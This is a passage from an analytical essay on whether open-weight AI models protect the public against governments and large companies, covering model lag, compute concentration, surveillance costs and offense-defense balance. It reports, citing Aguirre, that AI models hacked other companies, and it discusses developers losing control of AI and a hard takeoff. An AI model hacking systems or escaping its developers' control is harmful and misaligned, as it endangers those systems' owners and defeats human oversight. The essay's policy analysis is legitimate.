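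Secrecy also keeps progress from reaching everyone at the same time. OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. The largest developers can hire the best researchers and keep what they discover, and some design their own chips. Some algorithms also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The worked example leaves out these advantages, each of which makes the leader's f better than the small actor's.

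### When a lead matters

For some tasks, being ahead stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth almost nothing. Once a leader is close to the best possible performance, further progress helps it little, while everyone else continues to catch up. Some of the public's uses of AI are probably like this. A journalist sorting leaked contracts needs a model that reads them correctly. If a cheap model can do that, a government ministry's better model doesn't make her results any worse.

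Contests are different because even a small advantage decides who wins. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of trading, where a tiny advantage in speed is worth money, and law, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. If campaigners sue the ministry and both sides prepare their cases with AI, the campaigners may gain little from a model that would have seemed remarkable a year earlier if the ministry has a better one.

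A leader can also keep its position after losing its technical advantage. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, and people who already use those products may not bother to switch to an equally good rival. Leaders may have lower costs because of their size, or use their market power to shut competitors out. As a result, an excellent alternative could be available to the public but have few users.

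A leader has least to fear from others just after a new capability appears, when nobody else has it. The length of this period therefore matters for premise 2, and researchers have tried to measure it.

### The measured lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the best model of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch's researchers measured the gap for each day by finding the last date when the best model then available was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

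The test is generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of the time. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch later estimated that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, covering 8 points would take about seven months. Four months is therefore at the low end of what these data support.

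The lag has not changed much for some time. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, or about 7 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at 5 points on 1 September 2026, or about four months of progress. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, promotes open AI, but it used Epoch's scores.

Open models fall further behind the leading models on tests that their developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the benchmark WeirdML, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference may arise because outside companies host open models badly, which would lower the models' scores on private tests. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern when it ran a model on its own servers. CAISI's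 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this Chinese open-weight model scored 75% on a public software benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model from six months earlier. It had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

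Governments have paid particular attention to AI's hacking skills, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

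On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this simulation as a model released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

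Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives the latest estimate, dated 16 October 2026. GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber skills, scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Lyptus Research had found a lag of 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Because the tests differ, Epoch's longer lag does not show that open models have fallen further behind since AISI's report in July.

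A model that trails the leaders can still be very capable. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each.

### Why months and not years

People can download models that others spent millions of dollars to train. The worked example gave a wait of years because it assumed they could use only models they train themselves. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, and the strongest open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese companies. The public is therefore as far behind the leaders as the best developer that gives its model away.

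These developers have much less money than the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If costs fell threefold a year, it would take about two years to make up a tenfold disadvantage. Some developers have caught up much faster. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index to GPT-5's 150. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5's compute speculative, but even if that figure were far off, Moonshot would still have used considerably less compute.

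Followers save compute partly by copying ideas. Once a leader has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth trying. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI's first.

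They can also train on the outputs of a better model, which is called distillation. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Only about four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude, and MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens.

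Ho, who also wrote the Epoch essay, thinks distillation can make training several times more efficient, though he calls the evidence patchy. He doubts it can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Copies much smaller than the original also lose ability. On a mathematics competition test, R1 solved 80% of the problems, a copy with 32 billion parameters solved 73%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 29%. A follower can learn only from models it can access, so a leader can prevent distillation of its best model by keeping that model to itself.

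Chinese developers may have other advantages. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, suggests in his newsletter Interconnects that they have had fewer users to serve, which leaves more of their compute for training. He also thinks that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method.

### Kimi K3

Ho concluded in April 2026 that developers with a tenth of the compute probably could not fully compete at the frontier. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot launched Kimi K3. It ranked second on one general index of model quality, third on another, and first in a contest where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it. Lambert called it a true frontier model and estimated that the gap between open and closed models was perhaps three to five months, rather than the six to nine that people had been debating.

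Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this with a remark Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in May that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. A Chinese model that rivalled the best American ones on important benchmarks came out ten weeks later.

But those benchmarks mostly tested other skills, and Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It never took full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. So Amodei's estimate may still have been about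 right in July, even though Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in other respects.

It is unclear why Kimi K3 was so uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be the reason. A developer that learns from a rival's answers would gain least in areas where the rival refuses to answer. But Lambert thinks distillation contributed little to the model. Neither has direct evidence, because Moonshot has not disclosed enough about its training data.

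This unevenness is partly good for people who want to check the powerful, because they are more likely to need help with reading, writing and programming than with breaking into networks. But a ministry that wanted to break into its critics' phones would need hacking skills, where the closed models were furthest ahead.

### What a lag in months leaves out

All these measurements start from models that people outside the developer could test. Epoch acknowledges that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so its figure may be too low. If a company used a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open model matched it four months after release, the public would be ten months behind the company rather than four.

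Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in reliability. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular concludes that the remaining gap has less to do with knowledge of cybersecurity than with keeping a long operation on course and recovering from setbacks. The same weakness could affect the journalist with thousands of leaked pages. Mozilla reports that Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% on a test of finding several facts scattered through a million-token text.

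Hardware also limits which models people can run. Forkast gives the size of Kimi K3's weights as 1.4 terabytes, or half a byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 18 of them just to hold the model. People with less hardware have to use a weaker model. On the general index that Mozilla uses, the best score falls by ten points for models that fit on a single server and by 23 for those that fit on a single chip. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. For someone who wants to run AI at home, where no company can see what they ask, a year is therefore a better estimate of the lag than four months. They could also rent a larger model cheaply from a hosting company, but they would then depend on a company again.

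Finally, the lag measures how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier is a different question. AISI warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose cyber skills jumped sharply in April 2026. Lambert expects open models to keep chasing closed ones, and has written in Interconnects that the best closed models keep making new tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

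### What could end the releases

The short lag depends on a few companies continuing to give away models that cost a lot to train. Lambert says Chinese developers began doing this because it brought them users, attention and feedback, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. A company that no longer needs these may prefer to charge. Kimi K3 attracted so many customers that Moonshot temporarily had to stop accepting new subscriptions.

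Companies have changed their minds before about whether to release their models' weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but by early 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next main model closed. Baidu moved the other way after DeepSeek's success with R1. Alibaba used to keep its largest models closed, but days after Kimi K3's launch it announced that it would release the weights of one with 2.4 trillion parameters. These reversals make the supply of open-weight models hard to predict, but they also mean that the supply can continue if one company withdraws.

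A government could affect many companies at once. In the week of Kimi K3's launch, China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly committed the country's AI industry to open source. Lambert takes this to mean that the Chinese government does not think current models are very dangerous, and expects it to intervene if it changes its mind. People in other countries therefore rely on the continued approval of a government that censors its own citizens for access to these models. Some American officials wanted restrictions, but Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would make Moonshot's weights harder for law-abiding Americans to use without stopping the company from publishing them.

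Developers of open models might also keep publishing but still fall behind. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so the difference in compute may grow. Ho thinks the gap between Chinese and American models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, though he is less sure about the longer term.

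If the releases stopped, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, but they would fall another month behind the leaders every month until independent developers could afford to train something better themselves. In the worked example, an actor with $1 million had to wait about four years to afford this.

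## Why the same model gives more power to whoever has more compute

Even if everyone could download the best AI model on the day its developer finished it, people with more hardware would get more out of it. A model's weights are like the skill of one worker, and in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, any number of copies can share that skill. Inference compute determines how many copies can run, how fast they run and how long each can work on a problem.

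Extra compute can also improve the answers. A copy can reason longer before it replies, or write many solutions and pick the best. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk about reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, describes how their accuracy on many tasks rises as users spend more on running them. Someone with more compute may therefore get better answers, as well as more work, from the same weights.

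### Turning money into labour

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, explained in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview why this could concentrate power. Today, a billionaire who wants a lot done has to hire people, who have particular skills and refuse some kinds of work. Organisations stop gaining from extra staff beyond a certain size, and new workers take years to raise. Hadshar expects AI to remove these limits, because its user can make more copies "just with more money, just with more compute". Wealth would then buy power more directly than it does now.

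She says she would not worry if AI made everyone much more capable. But she expects rich people to have much more compute, so the same technology would help them more. Suppose a campaign group has 10 staff and a company has 10,000. Both obtain the same model, and each copy does as much work as one person. If the group can run 100 copies and the company 10 million, the group can do 11 times as much as before, but the company can do 91,000 times as much as the group, up from 1,000 times.

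This depends on AI doing most of the work that people do now. If AI never advanced beyond its current level, Hadshar would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. She also accepts that a shortage of compute could slow the process. Her argument is a forecast, and she does not measure how much of it has come true. One early sign is that OpenAI's researchers have been doubling their spending on coding agents roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*. People with plenty of compute are evidently buying more AI labour, though spending does not show how much more they achieve.

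### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, about five million H100-equivalents or roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad.

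These estimates come from company disclosures and analysts' reports and do not cover every chip. They also compare chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, but running a model also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. A company's share of H100-equivalents is therefore only a rough guide to its share of the model copies that could run.

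The owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, and Google and Meta use much of theirs for other things than their most advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
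| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) has a main estimate of 16 million for all the AI compute then in operation, which would put the five developers' share at 38%. If new chips took six months to install rather than the three assumed, the total would be 12 million and their share about half.

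Most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers, but the public does not control it either. Some of the rest runs the systems that choose advertisements and posts for Google's and Meta's users. Some goes to smaller developers, to robotics and biology, and to companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. Ordinary people benefit most directly from the compute used to run open-weight models.

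Frontier developers' share of the world's compute may also grow. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and kept growing at those relative rates, they would have about 80% within five years. Such growth may not last, because the industry's annual spending is already approaching 1% of world output.

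### Owning, renting and cutting off

A company that rents chips decides what they do until its contract ends, when the owner can refuse to renew. For instance, xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its rival Anthropic. A developer can also earn money from chips it neither owns nor controls. When Amazon or Microsoft runs a developer's model for its own cloud customers, the developer may be unable to move those chips to other work, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

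States also rent computing power. Britain's intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly keep their secrets on Amazon's platform, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*. A supplier that can cut off access has power over other powerful actors as well as the public. A government that wanted to misuse rented compute on a large scale would need its supplier to keep providing it.

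*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides a country's control into three levels: how much AI compute is on its territory, which country the data centres' owners come from, and which country the chips' sellers come from. The study covers nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports its finding that 132 of 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres, had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in only 33 countries, and only 24 countries had the hardware for training. *Between Concentration and Decentralization* (Lau, 2026) cites the study's figure of 80% to 95% for Nvidia's share of the AI chip market, so almost every country depends on one American company at the third level.

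The count covers public cloud services, so a country missing from it may still have chips in universities, private companies or the army. Its citizens can also rent computing power abroad, but the foreign provider or its government can cut them off. Several American companies sell "sovereign" AI services to governments worried about this. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services can increase domestic control but often only change how a country depends on its suppliers.

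### Eight chips and a million

Suppose a newsroom has eight H100 chips and a company has a million, slightly fewer than Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Both run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, so they fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on the newsroom's chips.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text this model can produce. A rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips manages about 400,000 tokens a second if each request has 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. Counting each of those chips as 2.5 H100s, this comes to about 2,200 tokens a second per H100-equivalent. Let each copy write 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed that Epoch assumes users expect:

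- The newsroom can run 8 × 2,200 ÷ 35, or about 500 copies.
- The company can run 1,000,000 × 2,200 ÷ 35, or about 63 million copies.

Long documents reduce both numbers. When each request includes 128,000 tokens to read, Epoch's estimate of total output falls fortyfold, which leaves the newsroom with 12 copies and the company with 1.6 million. Actual H100s would run fewer copies because they have less memory than the newer chips, but the company would still have 125,000 times as many as the newsroom.

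Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* tries to convert copies of a model into an equivalent number of human workers, for the time when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. It estimates that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference and produced some 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at a normal speed gets through about 240,000 tokens' worth of words in a working day, while GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens for software tasks that take a person a day. Combining the two comparisons gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. At the median rate, the newsroom's chips would do the work of about 120 people and the company's the work of 15 million. These figures apply only to tasks that the AI can do.

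If the newsroom obtained a leaked surveillance contract of 128,000 tokens, perhaps 200 dense pages, one copy of the model could read it and write a 1,000-token summary in under a minute. Other copies could check the summary, and at Epoch's rates the newsroom could get through about 38,000 such contracts a day. The company's 63 million copies would add little, because a few careful readings are enough to find what is in a contract.

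Suppose instead that the task is to monitor every message in a country of 50 million people. Each person's messages and transcribed calls come to 8,000 tokens a day, and the model writes a 1,000-token report on each person. The newsroom's chips could cover 1.5 million people a day, or 3% of the country, while the company's chips could cover everyone in 23 seconds.

But a government would not need anything like a million chips for this:

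| Task, for 50 million people | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|
| Read each person's messages from that day, once a day | about 260 |
| Read each person's last 128,000 tokens, once a day | about 10,500 |
| Read each person's last 128,000 tokens, every hour | about 250,000 |

Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre, which is at most $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent. At that price, the 260 H100-equivalents needed for the simplest version of mass surveillance would cost $13 million a year. An ordinary interior ministry could afford that without having nearly as much compute as the leading AI developers. Using a smaller model to pick out suspicious messages first would reduce the cost further.

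The calculation leaves out much of what surveillance requires. The ministry would have to collect the messages, some of which are encrypted, and act on the reports. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would produce 50,000 false reports a day. The ministry could use more compute to check them, but it would eventually need officers to make arrests.

### Limits on what more copies can do

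Running more copies of a model helps most when the work is easy to divide among them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts manufacturing with research. A factory owner who doubles all the inputs can at least make twice as many of the same product, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced little more than one team would have alone.

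Trammell gives two reasons why research does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. Some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and researchers have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. Copies of one model have a particular weakness because their biases are the same. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But copies can share notes instantly and need no training, so he thinks they may be much easier to coordinate than people.

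His argument is about scientific progress, but the distinction also applies to misuse. Surveillance can be split among copies almost perfectly, because each copy can read one citizen's messages without waiting for the others. Looking for security flaws in thousands of separate programs also splits well. Planning a coup does not, because each part of the plan depends on the rest. A leader with 63 million copies might get a better plan than a leader with 500, but it would be far less than 125,000 times better.

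### Could the public pool its hardware?

Eight chips is a small share of the computing power the public could use in total. Epoch AI estimates that the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce between 150,000 and 7 million Kimi K2.6 tokens a month for every person on earth. By the measure used for digital workers, an equal share would give each person from less than a day to about a month of extra human thinking every month. But a few companies own most of the hardware, so people would have to rent it or combine what they own.

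Scattered machines are badly suited to training a large model, because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data as they work, but they are better suited to running one. According to *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a single device can run a model of up to about 70 billion parameters if it is compressed enough. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists document review among the uses where slow answers do little harm. Thousands of volunteers could therefore divide a large leaked archive among themselves and run a model on it overnight.

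But they would be using a model much smaller than Kimi K2.6, and the journalist would have to trust strangers' computers with her documents. Lau notes that encryption that protects data during processing adds so much computation that it is impractical when results are needed immediately. She also describes online organisations that were meant to be run by their members, but few took part and a handful of wealthy ones gained control.

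A company can give all its copies of a model the same instruction, but 125,000 newsrooms with eight chips each would first have to agree on what to do. Reaching agreement could take too long for them to mount a common defence against a fast attack. Agreement matters less for investigation, because newsrooms with different suspicions may find abuses that a single central team would miss.

Renting chips is more practical than buying them, and it lets a newsroom use a thousand for one day. But renters compete with the largest developers. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch also estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing only 3.4-fold. If this continues, it expects the best models to become more expensive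 and everyday users to move to smaller ones, unless somebody reserves capacity for those users. Epoch calls the demand figures highly uncertain, and it expects small models to improve fast enough that these users would be no worse off than today.

### What falling prices change

The price of AI is falling about 13-fold a year, according to a September 2026 headline in Epoch AI's newsletter. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of any given level of benchmark performance had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models.

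If the whole 13-fold fall came from needing less compute, the simplest surveillance of 50 million people would take 20 chips after a year instead of 260. The newsroom's eight chips could then process 40% of the country's messages. The newsroom has no reason to do this, but a city police force or a large employer might. Falling prices narrow the gap between big and small actors on a job of fixed size, so more actors can carry out surveillance.

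### Misuse that depends on numbers

A leader who wants to forge a document, find a legal pretext for postponing an election or choose an official to blackmail needs a good model but not many copies of it, so having more compute helps little. Journalists and lawyers who want to expose the plan don't need many copies either, so open-weight models can put them on roughly equal terms if they can get the evidence.

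A government ministry that uses AI for surveillance, censorship or personalized propaganda needs enough copies of the model to cover the population. The public cannot match this with its own hardware, and would gain little from trying, because reading the ministry's files is a much smaller job than reading everyone's messages. Once the ministry has enough chips to cover everyone, each additional chip helps it less. It needs only a small share of total compute to reach that point, so reducing the largest companies' share would do little to prevent this kind of misuse.

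Having more copies of a model, like having a better model, matters most in contests. An attacker with more copies can probe more systems for flaws, and defenders need copies too if they are to find those flaws first. In public debate, Hadshar worries that AI-powered organisations could poison opinion against their opponents. People can read only so much, so the millionth message persuades fewer of them than the first, but enough messages can still make a newsroom's reporting hard to find.

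AI research is also such a contest, and running more copies of a model can help produce a better one. A company that assigns a million copies to improving its next model may make less than a million times as much progress as one copy would, for the reasons Trammell gives. But it can keep the improvements for its own use, and every copy it runs afterwards will be better than the one the newsroom downloaded.

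## Whether having the same AI protects people or only arms them

Premise 3 is that people are safer if they have AI close to what the powerful use. Suppose the newsroom and the ministry run the same model. The model may help the newsroom block an attack, for example by finding a flaw in the newsroom's software before the ministry's hackers do. It may help deter an attack, if the newsroom can threaten enough damage in return. Or it may only give both sides a new way to attack, which protects nobody.

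Even states do better when they can block attacks than when they have to deter them. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) modelled two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states did best when defenders had a large advantage, because attacking was hard and they could keep the peace with few weapons. They did worst when attackers had a moderate advantage, because each state needed many weapons to deter the other. When attackers had a large advantage, war was likely but tended to be smaller, quicker and cheaper.

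Citizens are less able than states to deter attacks. A newsroom would have to know who attacked it, be able to strike back and survive the response. If it hacked the ministry in return, the police would have a reason to arrest its staff. It can realistically threaten exposure, lawsuits and lost votes. AI can help it prepare these threats, but they still depend on courts and voters. Premise 3 therefore depends mainly on blocking attacks.

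### Many AIs checking one another

Mark Zuckerberg has defended the idea in Altman's 2015 answer about Dr. Evil, that many AIs would stop the occasional bad one. In his July 2024 essay on open-source AI, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater compute to check bad actors who have less. He compared this to Meta's social networks, where the company's large AI systems catch people who use smaller ones.

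This argument applies to misuse by small actors, whom larger ones would restrain, but it includes no account of who would restrain the larger ones. On hostile states, Zuckerberg argued mainly that they would steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mostly disadvantage America's allies.

A year later, Zuckerberg was more cautious, saying that the risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might require Meta to be careful about what it releases openly (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). He returned to the argument on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Likewise, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would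 use it to repair their systems.

The comparison with lawyers works because courts have judges and rules that limit what the richer side can do. Hacking has no judge, so the second example needs a separate argument that defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Zuckerberg points out that widely used open-source software has become more secure because more people look for its flaws. He adds that companies handling security incidents, such as the model-hosting site Hugging Face, have recently relied on open models to repair flaws in their own systems.

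He also wants the balance of power to favour individuals, which is hard to combine with his view that the "defenders", who he says include the police and the military, must always have more power and resources than bad actors. He expects defenders to have more compute and sometimes better models, and proposes that developers give the government early versions of new models before training ends. A ministry that defends the public against criminals may also abuse the public, and this proposal would increase its lead over its critics.

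Platformer objected that Zuckerberg's essay treats AI safety as a matter of who holds power, when people may lose control of the systems themselves. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made a similar point in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and he asked why anyone expected to control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that shared access to open AI helps protect things like voting systems against AI-assisted hacking. But he wanted many competing suppliers, since only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models. If everyone used one company's models, the models might also share blind spots,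 which would make them poor at checking one another.

### Alexander's reply, eleven years on

Alexander had raised the problem of control in 2015, in his reply to Altman and Musk. He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about, because anyone who could control a superintelligent AI would already have solved the hardest problem. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as it takes to make it safe, and Dr. Amoral, who saves time by skipping the tests and so wins any fair race. Dr. Good's best hope is to be far ahead, and she loses that lead if she publishes her work.

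He then argues that AI might go from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond the human level within weeks, which he calls a "hard takeoff". Giving everyone their own AI would then be pointless, since there would be almost no time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controls. Open publication protects against someone abusing sole possession of AI, but he thinks such abuse would be much less bad than human extinction. He also argues that the government would break up a company that grew too powerful, as it had threatened to do to Microsoft. A company could only avoid this if its AI overtook the government too quickly for anyone to respond, which would also be a hard takeoff.

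The best answer starts from Alexander's concession that OpenAI's plan makes most sense if AI improves slowly, because there will then probably be many roughly equal AIs that people can adjust until they cooperate. So far, AI has improved quickly but not overnight. Several companies have models near the frontier, and open models follow within months.

His comparison of harms also overlooks that the government itself could abuse AI. A state that uses AI to silence its critics will not break itself up. He also expected software to leak, because hackers put each new version of Windows online within days. But today's leading companies sell only their models' answers, so customers have no copy to leak.

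This answer doesn't address the risk of developers losing control of their AI. The hacking incidents that Aguirre mentions suggest that this can happen with models well short of superintelligence. A decade of gradual progress also doesn't guarantee that future progress will be gradual. Zuckerberg accepts in the Meta essay that an AI able to improve itself might get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. It could then outmatch everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. He proposes that companies committed to empowering people build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while still devoting most of it to people's own goals. The public's safety would then depend on how much those companies spend and whether they keep that commitment.

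### More effort can favour attackers, then defenders

Whether giving everyone an AI that can hack makes everyone safer depends on what happens when attack and defence both grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, describe an attack with a function F(A, D), the attacker's expected success after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Older definitions treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so if $3 million of attack just overcame $1 million of defence, $6 million should just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can change as both sides spend more.

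They give the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, because an invader can walk round it, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of cost, and Germany attacked through the gap in 1940. In their models of invasions and of attacks on software, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first, because there are many gaps to exploit. Beyond some level, it helps the defender, who begins to close all the gaps.

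A simple calculation shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, both sides search for them with the same AI, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker succeeds if it finds a flaw the defender missed. In the last column, the attacker searches a thousand times as hard as the defender, and each extra hour of searching finds the same fraction of the remaining flaws.

| Chance that the defender finds any given flaw | Attacker's chance of success with equal effort | With a thousand times the defender's effort |
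|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 61% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | 65% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

When both sides put in equal effort, attackers do best in the middle of the table. AI that takes both sides from finding 1% to finding 50% greatly harms the defender, while AI that takes both from 50% to 99% greatly helps it. The last column shows that a very large advantage in compute is decisive against a defender who has barely looked, but almost worthless against one who has found nearly everything, because so little is left for the attacker to find.

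The calculation generously assumes that the defender acts. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to AI, notes that the result helps only organisations that are likely to invest in defence, such as the leading technology companies. The calculation also assumes that the defender's AI could find every flaw if it searched for long enough. If a government has a better, unreleased model, there may be flaws that only the government can find, however hard the defender searches.

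Defensive AI may also become a target. In the model from *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and erodes the defender's AI. The erosion is zero while the defender has no AI and grows as the defender invests more in it. A defender could therefore start with an advantage and lose it by investing. This is a theoretical reason to doubt Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful second stage, and it is an open question how strong the effect is in practice.

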